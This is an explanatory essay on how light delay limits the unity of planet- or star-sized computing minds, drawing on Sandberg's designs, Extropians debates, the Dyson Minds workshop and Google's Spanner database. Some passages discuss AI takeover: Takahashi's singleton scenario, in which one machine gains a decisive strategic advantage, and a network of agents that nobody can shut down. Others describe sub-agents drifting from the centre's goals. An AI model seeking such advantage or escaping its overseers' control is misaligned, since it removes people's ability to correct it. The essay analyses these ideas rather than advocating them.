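# Whether a planet-sized or orbital intelligence would break up into sub-agents, and how the parts might organise themselves

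## What it would mean for a very large intelligence to break up

Writers on the far future of computing have described thinking machines that cover a planet, fill a shell of satellites around one, or form a swarm around a star. They often call the planet-sized kind a Jupiter brain. No such machine exists, but because no signal travels faster than light, information would always take time to pass between its parts. Many of these writers therefore expect a very large intelligence to break up into parts that make their own decisions. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "break up" means.

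Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, and 500 seconds to get from the Sun to the Earth's orbit. A person on the telephone would hardly notice the shortest of these delays, but it would be noticeable to a machine that thinks much faster. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his answer to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), wrote that an artificial neuron can run a million times faster than a biological one. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, reprinted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he describes a whole mind running at that speed, which would get through a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

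For a mind running a million times faster than a human one, the 67 milliseconds a signal takes to reach the other side of the planet would feel like about 19 hours. The answer to a question sent there would arrive after what felt like a day and a half, and both ends would have gone on thinking in the meantime. The factor of a million is a claim about components, and a whole mind might well run slower. The delay would then feel proportionally shorter, but even at a thousand times human speed it would feel like more than a minute each way.

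### The delay ratio

Felt time is a loose measure, since a machine need not feel anything and could simply wait. Anders Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a survey of the physical limits on very large computers, gave a stricter one. It goes by the name of delay ratio in what follows:

S = length / (signal speed × step time)

The step time is the duration of one elementary operation, such as a clock cycle in a chip or the firing of a neuron. S is then the number of steps that pass while a signal crosses the system. A human brain is about 0.1 metres long, its signals travel at about 100 metres per second, and a neuron's step takes about a millisecond, so S = 0.1 / (100 × 0.001) = 1. Sandberg put S between 0.001 and 0.01 for an ordinary microprocessor of 1999, so a signal could cross the chip in at most a hundredth of a step.

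The table gives the same quantity for larger distances, assuming signals travel at the speed of light. The one-nanosecond step is a millionth of the neuron's step.

| Distance | Light delay | Felt delay at a million times human speed | S with a 1-millisecond step | S with a 1-nanosecond step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 1 microsecond | 1 second | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Half-way round the Earth | 67 milliseconds | 19 hours | 67 | 67 million |
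| Across Jupiter | 0.47 seconds | 5 days | 470 | 470 million |
| Earth to Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days | 1,300 | 1.3 billion |
| Sun to Earth's orbit | 500 seconds | 16 years | 500,000 | 500 billion |

The size at which light delay starts to hold a mind back depends on which timescale is used. A neuron fires in about a millisecond, but the human mind acts over hundreds of milliseconds. Sandberg used the slower figure when he estimated that a human-like mind running at normal speed could stretch over 30,000 kilometres, which light crosses in a tenth of a second, before the delay began to hold it back. Size alone therefore need not break a mind up. A machine as wide as the Earth could hold together at human speed, but light delay would become a problem if it ran much faster.

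There is reason to think that designers would want the machine to be fast and have room to make it faster. In a later paper, Sandberg (2018) observed that computing power still seems far from any fundamental limit, while communication speed has already reached its limit. Since the speed of light is fixed, S will rise for a machine of any given size if processing steps keep getting shorter.

A large S does not settle the question either. Sandberg noted that humans react quickly, although their brains as a whole are slow, because low-level systems do most of the work on their own and slower, higher-level ones step in when needed. He conjectured that minds with many more such layers could grow much larger and stay unified at the top. His analogy is with the human brain, where S is about 1, and it may not hold for a mind where S is 67 million.

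### Three kinds of unity

A system can be one thing in several respects, and people who disagree about break-up often have different respects in mind.

The parts of a very large intelligence may have a shared state, meaning that they all work from the same up-to-date record of facts and decisions. Suppose a mountain rescue team searches four valleys, out of radio contact, following a plan that its leader set in the morning. Nobody knows what the others have found since, so the team no longer has a shared state. Each member still walks the route the leader assigned, and they all still want to find the lost hiker.

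Central control means that one part, or one procedure, decides what all the parts do. Two parents who share a live calendar on their phones can manage without central control, because both see the same entries and want the same things for their children. Each can settle the day's errands without asking the other.

The parts have common goals if they rank outcomes in the same way, even if they know different things. A small firm can lack common goals when its department heads read the same accounts every morning and carry out what the director decides, because each would still rather see the money go to their own department.

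Fragmentation is the loss of shared state, central control or common goals between parts, and the word is of little use unless the writer specifies which of these is lost. A sub-agent is a part of a larger system that perceives, decides and acts for a time without instructions from the rest. Each parent in the example is a sub-agent, and so is a rescuer who has to choose a path when the plan no longer covers the situation. A system can therefore consist of sub-agents without any conflict between them.

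Light delay rules out shared state, in the strict sense of an up-to-date record, because no part can know what a distant part did a moment ago. The parts can still agree on a record of the past, as worldwide databases do. Delay also limits central control, though less severely. A centre can issue plans in advance and revise them when reports arrive, but it cannot decide how a distant part should respond to something that has just happened there. Two parts can want the same thing without ever exchanging a message, so delay leads their goals to diverge only if something else changes those goals in the meantime.

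### Who has expected a break-up

People imagined a planet-sized mind before they worried that it might break up. In an August 1999 mailing-list message, Sandberg guessed that the novelist Olaf Stapledon was the first to suggest such a mind. The worry developed on the Extropians list, a 1990s email forum for people interested in radical technology. Much of the argument there was in quick replies of a few lines, and the arithmetic is sometimes unreliable.

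Forrest Bishop gave an early and clear account of how this could happen in *Re: Goo prophylaxis: consensus* (1997). He wrote that if a mind has several centres in different places, each will change somewhat in the time a signal takes to reach the next. If the delay is long enough, one centre may develop "a will and outlook" too different from another's for the two to count as one mind. He thought this would make a single planet-wide identity very complicated, one across the Solar System very unlikely, and one spanning the stars impossible.

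Bishop argues that delay would give the centres different information, and that this would give them different wills. The first step follows from physics, but the second requires that a centre's goals change with its experience, and faster than messages from the other centres can correct them. Bishop gave no estimate of that rate, so his three grades of difficulty are best read as an informed hunch.

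Earlier in the same thread, Hal Finney (1997) reached a milder conclusion. He thought a super-mind might find it convenient or necessary to give its parts some autonomy, and that the parts might then disagree about how to divide resources, much as people are sometimes torn between two options. This would mean a loss of central control and some friction, but well short of a split. Paul Hughes (1997), replying to Bishop, agreed with him on economic grounds. He compared a single Jupiter-sized mind to the Soviet economy and a network of smaller minds to a market, and expected the network to produce more complexity and a greater variety of viewpoints. This would be a reason to prefer many minds even if signals were instantaneous.

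Dan Clemmensen (1997) objected in the same thread the next morning. He argued that if human consciousness already arises from many interacting sub-entities, as the "society of mind" theory has it, then the presence of sub-entities does not show that there is more than one intelligence. This seems right, but he was badly wrong to claim that a nerve pulse takes about as long to cross a brain as light takes to cross a star. At 100 metres per second, the pulse takes about a millisecond, whereas light takes more than four seconds to cross the Sun. The human case therefore gives less reason than he supposed to expect a very large intelligence to stay unified.

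A second exchange, in October 1998, began with the claim that tiny posthumans would stand no chance against a Jupiter brain. Mark Grant asked how fast anyone could think when light takes nearly a second to cross their brain. (For Jupiter the figure is about half a second, which is still a long delay.) den Otter (1998), in *Re: Lilliputian Posthumians*, proposed running the "essential self" on a small part of the mass and using the rest as a backup, or for slower, unconscious work that the central unit could interrupt in good time. This keeps central control, but the part that makes decisions is no longer planet-sized, so the proposal gives up much of the original idea.

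John Clark estimated how large a brain could be and still count as one individual. Light travels about three million times faster than nerve signals, so a brain 600 miles wide (he first wrote 60) could have the same internal delay as a human one. He thought people would probably regard anything much larger as a colony of very similar, closely cooperating individuals, though he called this "a matter of taste". In the same thread, Grant (1998) asked what use such a brain would be, at human speed, against microscopic minds that think much faster. Clark answered that it would think three million times faster than a human being. That can be true of its local parts, but not of any thought that needs the whole brain, since by his own reckoning a signal takes as long to cross it as to cross a human head.

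In the same thread, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) thought the fair comparison was between one Jupiter brain and a crowd of small minds with the same total cost. den Otter replied that the crowd would have to cooperate flawlessly, and so be very like-minded, to match a rival that only had to make up its own mind. Hanson thought this sounded like the case for central economic planning. den Otter assumed that minds without central control would need near-perfect agreement on goals, while Hanson's point was that economies work without either.

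Keith Henson, who took part in the early discussions on the list, later drew the most drastic conclusion. In *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* he argued that a mind cannot "be of one mind" if much of it does not know the current situation, which is a claim about shared state. He expected uploaded people (human minds running as software) to speed themselves up as far as the hardware allowed, because quick thinking impresses others and nobody wants to be the slow one. At a million times human speed, they would all have to live within 300 metres of one another to keep the round-trip delay in conversation to no more than two subjective seconds. He pictured about 28 million of them living in a hollow sphere of that diameter, sunk in the deep ocean for cooling.

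Some of Henson's figures need correcting. At a million-fold speed-up, a signal's round trip to the other side of the Earth would feel like a day and a half, not three days, and one to the Moon like a month, not two. A round trip from the Earth to the far side of its orbit would feel like about 63 years, not 2,169. Henson used that last figure to suggest that the delay was too long for a single polity, but many states have lasted longer than 63 years. His figure of 300 metres is correct arithmetic, but it is a limit on easy conversation, and people who write letters can share a government and a purpose. A civilisation of small communities could still be large. Tim Freeman pointed out in a comment under Henson's essay that each community could send out offshoots until they had filled the universe with "squabbling fiefdoms".

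### Takahashi's argument from response speed

Koichi Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, made a more systematic case, which he had first published in Japanese in 2018. He sorts the long-run possibilities into four scenarios:

- In the singleton scenario one machine improves itself until it gains a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi defines as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. (A singleton is Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.)
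- In the multipolar scenario treaties or other outside factors stop the machines short of that point, though one of them may still reach it later.
- In the ecosystem scenario the machines run into limits on their performance before any of them can gain such an advantage. The result is a network of interdependent agents that nobody can shut down, because human life has come to rely on it.
- In the upper-bound scenario machines never become able to operate without human instructions.

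Light delay is an obstacle to the first of these. When several agents compete, control roughly similar amounts of mass and energy, and lack complete information, an agent gains an edge if it can predict what the others will do in time to act on the prediction. Its forecast must therefore reach further ahead than its rivals' reaction time and the signal delays on both sides. But the distance between an agent's main computing elements limits how fast it can react, so hardware placed further out adds computing power only for slow decisions. A machine that has to consult all its parts and answer within a millisecond must fit inside a radius of about 150 kilometres, or about 150 metres to answer within a microsecond.

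Financial trading already works this way on a small scale. Henson quotes a talk by Kevin Slavin about firms that hollow out buildings in Lower Manhattan to put their machines a few microseconds closer to the city's main internet connection.

Takahashi considers whether the agent could get around the limit by stationing copies of itself at distant places beforehand. The copies would respond to local events and coordinate through messages and forecasts. He answers that copies sharing decisions must also replicate information, and that theorems about distributed computers show a limit on how fast such a group can guarantee a joint answer. Adding copies therefore cannot extend the agent's advantage indefinitely. He regards the speed of light as a much stricter limit than the energy needed for computing, which reversible or quantum computers might partly avoid.

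This looks sound as an argument about shared state and central control, but it is weaker against singletons. It assumes rivals of comparable strength, and Takahashi allows that an agent with a lucky temporary lead might make that lead permanent before the others caught up. An agent with no rivals left would also have less need to react quickly. And the argument does not rule out common goals, because the copies in his workaround could each act alone on outdated information and still want the same thing.

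Other people expect copies with one goal to act as one, however far apart they are, because each would do what the others would have asked of it. On this view, light delay slows the whole down and causes some duplicated work, but it gives no part a reason to turn against another.

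## Designs for planet-sized and star-sized computers

Whether a very large machine could remain a single agent depends partly on its layout, and a few people have proposed quantitative designs. The most detailed are in the appendix to Sandberg's 1999 survey, and the most recent came out of a workshop at MIT in June 2025. These are all thought designs, produced without experiments or simulations. They are useful for finding out what known physics allows, but are much weaker evidence of how a mind on such hardware would behave.

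### Zeus, a solid planet

Sandberg's first design, Zeus, is a ball of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and about 1.8 times the mass of the Earth. He estimated that pressure would break the bonds between the carbon atoms in a solid diamond ball with a radius above roughly 9,760 kilometres. Builders could double the radius by halving the density, but signals would then take twice as long to cross.

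The basic unit is a node, a cluster of processors and memory that works semi-independently. Sandberg set its size so that the delay ratio, S, equals 1 inside it. He assumed a switch takes one picosecond (a trillionth of a second). Light travels 0.3 millimetres in that time, so a node is 0.3 millimetres wide.

Sandberg gave each node about a hundred links, roughly ninety-nine to near neighbours and one to a remote part of the ball, so that a message can get from any node to any other in a few hops. The long links average 12,000 kilometres, and although they are only a tenth of a micrometre thick (far thinner than today's optical fibres), each node's share of them takes up about 60 cubic millimetres. The node itself takes up 0.027 cubic millimetres, so the wiring fills some 2,200 times as much space as the processors and memory. Sandberg put the nodes in a layer about 1,350 metres deep at the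 surface and ran the links through the interior, much as the brain's cortex lies over the fibres that connect it. He reckoned that this arrangement wastes the least volume. It also puts the parts that produce most of the heat where they are easiest to cool.

The wiring problem gets worse with size. The number of nodes grows with the cube of the radius, and the long links also get longer, so the total length of wiring grows with the fourth power. A machine twice as wide, with the same pattern of links, has eight times the nodes and sixteen times the wiring. Its builders could save space by giving each node fewer long links, but distant regions would then have less influence on each other. This would push a large machine towards loosely connected parts even if signals were instantaneous.

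Light takes an average of 0.04 seconds to travel between two points on the surface of Zeus, so S, the number of steps a node completes in that time, is about 4 × 10¹⁰ for the whole object. A node that queries a distant one completes some 80 billion steps before the answer arrives, so distant nodes cannot share state at the speed at which they work. They could still exchange several messages in the time a person takes to press a button when a light comes on.

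Heat limits the traffic further. Zeus is heavier than the Earth, but at its working temperature of 4 kelvin it can radiate only about 10¹⁰ watts, roughly the output of ten nuclear reactors. Sandberg therefore relied on reversible computing, which never erases data and so in principle need not give off heat. Correcting errors does require erasure, and he expected communication to produce much of the heat as well. Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, a reply to den Otter, thought solid planets were already an obsolete design. He argued that a body that size would melt if it used all the power of a star, and that pumping coolant through it would waste most of its energy. He preferred to spread the computers out around the star.

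### Uranos, a swarm around a star

Sandberg's second design, Uranos, does the same. It is a swarm of separate machines, each orbiting a Sun-like star at the Earth's distance from the Sun. They range from solar collectors hundreds of kilometres across to microscopic devices that move between the larger machines and repair them. A signal takes an average of 660 seconds to travel between two nodes. With the same picosecond switches, S is about 7 × 10¹⁴, more than ten thousand times the figure for Zeus.

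In exchange, the swarm gets far more energy, so it could erase about 3 × 10¹³ times as many bits per second as Zeus. (Sandberg wrote 10²², which does not follow from his own rates.) He suggested using the swarm for processing and storing information in Zeus-like bodies orbiting outside it. Signals between most processors and the archive would then take minutes, so the processors would have to work from local copies of whatever they needed.

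A third design, Chronos, shows that size alone is a poor guide to S. It is a ball of quark matter with a radius of about 100 kilometres, but its components would switch on the timescale of nuclear reactions, so S would be about 3 × 10²⁰. Chronos is also the least believable of the three designs. It would have about 250,000 times the mass of the Sun, and Sandberg relied on rotation to stop it collapsing. A black hole of that mass would have a radius of about 740,000 kilometres, so it seems unlikely that any amount of rotation could prevent the collapse.

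Cooling also affects unity, as Sandberg worked out in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* If all the parts of an Earth-sized machine have to keep in step, it can tick only about 25 times a second. A faster one has to consist of smaller units, each in step internally, that exchange information at a slower pace. Slowing the machine down allows each unit to be larger, but it also reduces the heat that reversible computing gives off per cubic metre, so the whole machine can grow, and by more than its units do. At 3 percent of full speed, the heat per cubic metre falls a thousandfold. Each unit can then be about 30 times as wide, while the radius of the whole can go from 470 metres to 470 kilometres, so the number of units rises about 30,000-fold. Builders who want as much computing as possible would therefore make the machine slower and larger, which leaves it less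 unified.

### How far a human-speed mind could spread

Sandberg limits a mind running at human speed to a width of 30,000 kilometres. A signal crosses that distance in a tenth of a second, and the mind takes a few hundred milliseconds to act as a whole. A wider mind would have to slow down to keep its parts synchronised. Zeus is 18,000 kilometres across, so it fits within the limit even though its S is enormous.

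The estimate depends on how many exchanges a thought requires. Sandberg's figure allows only a few crossings in each act of the whole mind. If a decision takes ten exchanges, there and back, within 300 milliseconds, each crossing can last only 15 milliseconds and the limit shrinks to 4,500 kilometres, about a third of the width of the Earth. The limit also shrinks as the mind speeds up. If it is 30,000 kilometres at human speed, a mind a thousand times faster could be 30 kilometres wide, and one a million times faster could be 30 metres wide. A mind ten thousand times slower than a human one could fill Uranos.

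Sandberg conjectured that layers of control could get round this limit. The top layer of a very large mind would be extremely slow, but he thought this would do little harm to its performance, since faster layers would do most of the work. The top layer would experience the lower layers' quick work as its own. He drew on experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and others, which suggest that people take credit for actions that their brains began several hundred milliseconds before they became aware of them.

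A larger mind need not have many layers. The human mind as a whole takes at least a hundred times as long to act as a single neuron. If each layer of a larger mind were also a hundred times slower than the one below it, Zeus would need five or six layers between a single node and the whole, and Uranos seven or eight, about as many as the levels of command in a large army.

It is less clear what the layers would preserve. Libet's results concern a feeling of unity, and people seem to have that feeling partly because they are wrong about what they consciously decided. A top layer that made the same mistake might believe it was in charge of a machine that had stopped following it. Layering could preserve at most a limited form of central control, in which the top layer sets aims and the lower layers decide how to pursue them. This would work only while the lower layers accepted those aims. A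 brain's lower layers have little opportunity to reject them, since they share a body and die with it. The parts of Uranos would have more opportunity, because they would have their own power supplies and orbits.

### The Dyson Minds workshop

About 25 people, among them astronomers, engineers, computer scientists and philosophers, met at MIT on 3 and 4 June 2025 to discuss even larger machines. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the results. A Dyson Mind, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson, is a swarm of computers powered by a star or, in the case that interested the participants most, by the hot gas around a giant black hole at the centre of a galaxy. The participants wanted to work out what astronomers might see through telescopes, so their discussion of how such a mind would think is mostly qualitative. They are considering a simulator that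 would model computing, power, heat and delay together, but it is only a proposal so far.

Signals would take about ten minutes to cross a swarm around a Sun-like star, and from days to several years to cross one around a giant black hole. Curtis and colleagues suggest that these delays may do more than the power supply to determine whether the swarm is one intelligence or a loose federation of smaller ones.

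More power would mean longer delays, because machines would have to stay farther from a brighter source to avoid overheating. Around a black hole of a million solar masses that is taking in gas at close to the maximum steady rate, they would have to keep about a parsec (3.3 light years) away to stay at room temperature. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is so faint that they could orbit at about a hundred times the Earth's distance from the Sun, where a signal from the centre would take 14 hours to reach them. A swarm there would be about 2,000 times smaller but would have less than a millionth of the power.

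Builders face a similar trade-off within any one system. A single computer, or one ring of them in a low orbit, has short delays but catches little of the available energy. Adding rings catches more energy but lengthens the delays. One idea from the workshop would ease this trade-off by having much of the swarm collect energy over a wide area and beam it to a few compact processors with strong cooling, so that the fast thinking could stay in one place. This resembles den Otter's proposal to run the essential self on a small part of the mass.

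The machines in a swarm would also drift apart. Inner rings orbit faster than outer ones, so two computers that work closely together may later end up on opposite sides of the black hole. Curtis and colleagues suggest keeping the data in place while the hardware moves. Each machine would continually pass its data to the one behind it in the ring, so records that belong together would stay close together. The constant retransmission and error correction would use a significant share of the swarm's power.

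For very large amounts of data, it may be better to load a storage medium onto a courier craft and send it into an orbit that passes the destination. Suppose that the courier takes one orbital period to deliver its load. A radio link that carries C bits per second delivers C times the orbital period in the same time, so the two methods match when the courier carries

I = 2πC √(R³ / GM)

bits, where R is the radius of the orbit, M is the mass of the black hole and G is the gravitational constant. For a swarm one parsec from a black hole of ten million solar masses, the orbital period is about 30,000 years. If the radio link carries a few gigabits per second, the break-even load is around a zettabyte, or 10²¹ bytes. Matter could in principle store far more than that, and Curtis and colleagues conclude that couriers might be very common.

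That conclusion depends on having a single, fairly slow link. A million laser links would raise the break-even load at least a millionfold. Couriers also take thousands of years to cover a distance that a radio message covers in a few, so they could stock a distant archive but never keep it current. Curtis and colleagues therefore reserve them for bulk data that is not urgent, and send short, urgent messages by radio or light.

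Since no method of sending data removes the delay, they recommend designing the mind so that it does not need tight synchronisation. Their rule is "map locally, reduce rarely". The terms come from programming large groups of computers, where each machine processes its own share of the data (map) and a later step combines the results (reduce). In a Dyson Mind, each neighbourhood would do as much as it could alone, and the whole would pool results only when the task required it. Testing a billion candidate drugs is easy to divide up because each test is independent. An argument in which every step depends on the one before is hard to divide, so it is better worked out in one place.

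Curtis and colleagues think two existing techniques would suit such a mind. Evolutionary algorithms, which generate many candidate solutions and keep the best, could run separately in each region and exchange their best solutions when the orbits bring regions closer together. Mixture-of-experts systems send each problem to one of many specialised models, which could work for long periods without outside input, but Curtis and colleagues warn that these systems are a poor choice for anyone who wants a single coherent mind. The workshop's participants liked the evolutionary approach partly because distant regions would adapt to different conditions. This is harmless while selection acts only on solutions to a set problem. But if the regions that do well locally also get more hardware, selection may favour regions that look after themselves, and they could lose their common goals.

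The workshop also proposed layered control. Fast controllers would sit near the energy collectors and radiators, a handful of coordinators would manage each ring, and there would be a global synchroniser "if coherence is important to the Mind". Over time, the slower layers would shape the goals and incentives of the faster ones. This agrees with Sandberg's conjecture, but it is hardly independent support because he took part in the workshop.

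### Coherent minds, incoherent minds and the question of a maximum size

Curtis and colleagues distinguish two types of Dyson Mind. In a coherent mind, all the components remain bound together as a single entity. Its builders would have to add to the swarm piece by piece, with extraordinary continuity of purpose over tens of thousands of years. An incoherent mind is more like an ecosystem. Its clusters and lineages sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete, and may share little more than basic communication protocols. One part might broadcast its location to other civilisations when the rest wanted to stay hidden. The distinction doesn't depend on whether someone engineered the swarm or it emerged without a plan. An engineered swarm could be incoherent, and a coherent mind could set aside part of itself to run as an incoherent one.

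Even an incoherent swarm, whose parts want very different things, would need common traffic rules to survive. In Uranos, a machine travels about 40,000 kilometres along its orbit in the 22 minutes that an average message and its reply take, so it has to dodge debris without consulting the others. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025), an article on a website about interstellar research, reports the astronomer Brian Lacki's calculation that Jupiter's gravity would destroy an abandoned swarm in the Solar System within several hundred thousand years. Each collision can throw out hundreds of fragments, which cause further collisions until only dust is left. A few members who ignored the traffic rules could therefore endanger all the others.

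The workshop uses "coherent" without distinguishing between shared state, central control and common goals. A swarm that had only common goals might look incoherent from outside, but none of its parts would deliberately betray the others. The competing clusters in the workshop's ecosystem have a much more serious problem, because they no longer share goals.

This ambiguity makes it hard to assess the workshop's boldest claim, that there may be no limit to the size of a coherent mind if its architecture can adapt to the growing delays. One way to adapt is for every part to wait until it has heard from all the others. The mind can then keep its shared state and central control at any size, but it becomes very slow. The table allows one signal crossing for each tenth of a second of human thought, as Sandberg's 30,000-kilometre estimate does.

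| Machine | Time for light to cross it | Time the whole would need for one second of human thought |
|---|---|---|
| Zeus | 0.06 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Uranos | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| Swarm at 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, around a faint black hole | 28 hours | 12 days |
| Swarm one parsec from a bright black hole | 6.5 years | 65 years |

Few builders would accept the last of these, because nearly all the hardware would be idle nearly all the time and a far smaller rival could easily outthink it.

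The alternative is to let the parts run ahead on their own, as the workshop recommends. They would then share only a record of the past. In the largest swarm, a part would know nothing of what had happened on the far side in the last six and a half years. A central controller near the black hole would need at least 6.5 years to receive a report from the edge of the swarm and get a reply back, so it could usefully decide only things that would still matter by then. There would be many of these, such as where to build the next ring, or whether to nudge stars into the black hole to keep it bright, as the workshop suggests.

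The claim that there is no maximum size is most plausible for common goals, which do not depend on the speed of messages. But Curtis and colleagues make continuity of purpose a condition without explaining what would maintain it. They expect the slow layers to shape the goals of the fast ones. If a local controller at the edge of the largest swarm thought a million times faster than a person, it would have to remain willing to obey the centre through the equivalent of 6.5 million years of human thought between sending a report and receiving an instruction in return.

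## Google's Spanner, a worldwide database that keeps one record

Nobody has built a Dyson Mind, but engineers at Google have spent well over a decade keeping records consistent across computers in distant places. Their database, Spanner, can spread across hundreds of data centres. Corbett, Dean and colleagues (2012), in *Spanner*, described it as the first system to distribute data worldwide while guaranteeing everyone the same order of events. Google began trying it on live work in early 2011, and it now supports Gmail and YouTube. Spanner only stores data and does no thinking, but its measured performance shows how much overhead shared state adds.

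Google Cloud's *TrueTime and external consistency* illustrates the guarantee with a bank customer who has $50 in a current account and $50 in savings. She pays $200 into savings and, once the bank has confirmed the deposit, takes $150 out of the current account. The bank charges a penalty if her combined balance falls below zero. A computer that read the withdrawal but not the deposit would calculate a total of minus $50 and charge her the penalty. With Spanner, no reader anywhere can see the withdrawal without the deposit.

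Spanner gets around light delay by not counting a change as having happened until enough sites have stored it.

### How Spanner commits a change

Spanner divides its data into groups and keeps several copies of each group, usually in separate buildings or cities. One copy acts as leader. The copies use Paxos, a consensus method by which separate machines agree on one value or one order of events even if some fail.

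Spanner also needs good clocks. Its clock service, TrueTime, gives an earliest and a latest possible time and guarantees that the true time lies between them. In 2012 each machine checked its clock every 30 seconds against servers with GPS receivers or atomic clocks. Between checks, TrueTime allowed for a drift of 200 microseconds per second, which came to 6 milliseconds over the 30 seconds, and another millisecond covered the delay in reaching the servers. The stated error therefore rose from about 1 to 7 milliseconds between checks and averaged about 4. Judd (2023), in *Spanner under the hood*, reports that the error is now less than 1 millisecond in 99 percent of cases.

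A change to one group goes through these steps:

1. The leader locks the entries it is about to change, so that no other update can alter them.
2. It stamps the change with the latest time that its clock allows.
3. It sends the change to the other copies and waits until a majority, including itself, have stored it.
4. It waits until the earliest time that its clock allows is later than the stamp.
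5. It tells the other copies to apply the change, releases the locks and confirms the change to the user.

Suppose the error is 4 milliseconds either way and the leader's clock reads 100. The true time is between 96 and 104, so the leader stamps the change 104. That moment is certain to have passed only when the leader's clock reads 108, so the leader waits 8 milliseconds, twice the error, before confirming the change. Any change that begins after the confirmation will then get a later stamp, even on a machine that has never exchanged a message with the leader. Spanner can therefore avoid sending many messages, but it still needs the vote.

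In the 2012 tests, a write took about 14 milliseconds when the copies were less than a millisecond apart, with about 9 for the vote and about 5 for the clock wait. Judd reports that the wait now usually adds nothing because it overlaps with the vote. In its notes on Spanner Omni, a version that customers run without Google's atomic clocks, Google Cloud explains that clock error adds no delay as long as it is smaller than the round trip for the vote. Accurate clocks therefore matter less as the copies move further apart.

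Google's advertising system kept three copies of its data on the east coast of the United States and two on the west. Over one day, commits at a single site averaged 72 milliseconds, and commits involving several sites averaged 103. Distance may explain only part of this, because the three eastern copies were a majority of the five. Corbett and colleagues attributed the wide spread in these times to updates waiting for locks held by other updates.

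Agreement also takes longer when more groups have to take part. In another test, a change involving one group took 17 milliseconds, one involving 50 groups took 43, and one involving 200 took 151. A mind that consulted all its parts about everything would be slow even if those parts were all in the same building.

If a group loses its leader, the surviving copies elect a new one. Corbett and colleagues tested this by putting the leaders of 1,250 groups in one of five zones and shutting that zone down without warning. Reads fell almost to zero, then recovered after about ten seconds, as the old leaders' ten-second terms ran out and new leaders were elected. When they shut down a zone that had no leaders, reads continued as before.

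### New York, London and Tokyo

Suppose a group has copies in New York, London and Tokyo, with the leader in New York. Two copies make a majority, so the leader needs a reply from only one other copy. London is nearer, about 5,570 kilometres away. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second, so the round trip takes at least 56 milliseconds, and about 70 over real cables. Tokyo's reply takes longer and is needed only if London's doesn't come.

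The 70-millisecond round trip limits chains of updates in which each depends on the one before, but it does little to limit the total number of updates, because unrelated ones can cross the Atlantic at the same time. If New York has to wait for London's reply before starting the next update in a chain, it can complete only about 14 a second, and an argument of a thousand steps would take 70 seconds. New York could work out all thousand steps itself and commit only the conclusion in a single round trip, but then London would only be storing a copy.

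The table repeats the calculation for the Moon and Mars, on the assumption that a majority has to include copies on both worlds.

| Leader and nearest copy it needs | Round trip | Fastest chain of dependent updates | Felt length of a round trip at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and London | 0.07 seconds | 14 a second | 19 hours |
| Earth and Moon | 2.6 seconds | 23 a minute | 30 days |
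| Earth and Mars at their closest | 6.2 minutes | 230 a day | 12 years |
| Earth and Mars at their furthest | 45 minutes | 32 a day | 85 years |

A designer could speed up updates made on Earth by keeping two of the three copies there. This wouldn't help users on Mars, because their requests would still have to travel to Earth and back. They also couldn't change any data while the link was down.

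Google does much the same on Earth. According to Google Cloud's *Instance configurations*, voting copies are generally less than a thousand miles apart. Google doesn't offer an arrangement with voting copies in New York, London and Tokyo. Two of its arrangements span three continents, but all the voting copies in both are in Iowa, Oklahoma and South Carolina, and the copies in Europe and Taiwan are read-only.

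Distance also slows reads, because a copy asked for the latest data typically has to check with the leader first, according to Google Cloud. For the fastest reads far from the leader, Google recommends accepting data at least 15 seconds old. It also offers "read leases", which it says speed up distant reads of the latest data but slow down writes. Google Cloud adds that if the voting copies go offline, the distant ones soon stop answering too. Spanner therefore keeps a worldwide record largely by letting a few neighbouring sites decide what goes into it.

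### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Computer scientists have proved several limits on agreement between machines, and it is easy to read too much into them. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved the one known as FLP. They assumed that every message arrives eventually but may take any length of time, that the machines have no synchronised clocks, and that none can tell whether another has stopped or is merely slow. Under these conditions, if even one machine may stop without warning, no fixed procedure can both prevent conflicting decisions and guarantee that the machines ever reach one. (The theorem leaves aside the trivial procedure of always giving the same answer.)

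In the proof, the machines must choose between 0 and 1, and a situation is open if either outcome is still possible. If no starting situation were open, there would be two that differed only in one machine's input, one certain to lead to 0 and the other to 1. But that machine might stop before doing anything. The others would then have the same information in both situations and give the same answer, which is a contradiction. At least one starting situation must therefore be open. Fischer and colleagues then showed that from any open situation, the network can deliver whichever message is due, perhaps after some others, and leave the situation open. If this keeps happening, every message arrives but the machines never decide.

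The theorem rules out a guarantee of agreement, but agreement may still be quick and almost certain. Fischer and colleagues wrote that such problems may be solvable in practice if we make realistic assumptions about timing or use a procedure that finishes with probability 1. Spanner makes assumptions about timing when it replaces a leader whose term has run out.

FLP also has little to do with distance, because it depends on delays with no guaranteed limit, and these can occur within a single building. The delay to the Moon is long but predictable, so a machine on Earth can tell when a reply is overdue. Takahashi cites FLP in his case against distant copies, but his argument from response speed depends only on the light delay.

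The CAP theorem, named for consistency, availability and partition tolerance, concerns partitions, which are periods when some parts of a network cannot reach others. Gilbert and Lynch (2002), in *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*, proved that a system cannot guarantee both consistency and availability if messages may be lost. Consistency here means the system behaves as if a single machine handled all requests, one at a time. Availability means every working machine eventually answers every request it receives.

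The proof starts with a network cut in two, so that no messages pass between the sides. Someone writes a new value on one side, and then someone asks for the value on the other. Because the change hasn't reached the second side, that side must either return the old value, which is inconsistent, or not answer.

Gilbert and Lynch showed that a system can still have both properties while messages get through, if its machines have timers and message delay has a known limit. The machines give correct answers unless a reply is overdue, when they use old data instead. Without timers, a machine cannot tell a lost message from a late one, so a system that always answers will sometimes be wrong even when no message is lost.

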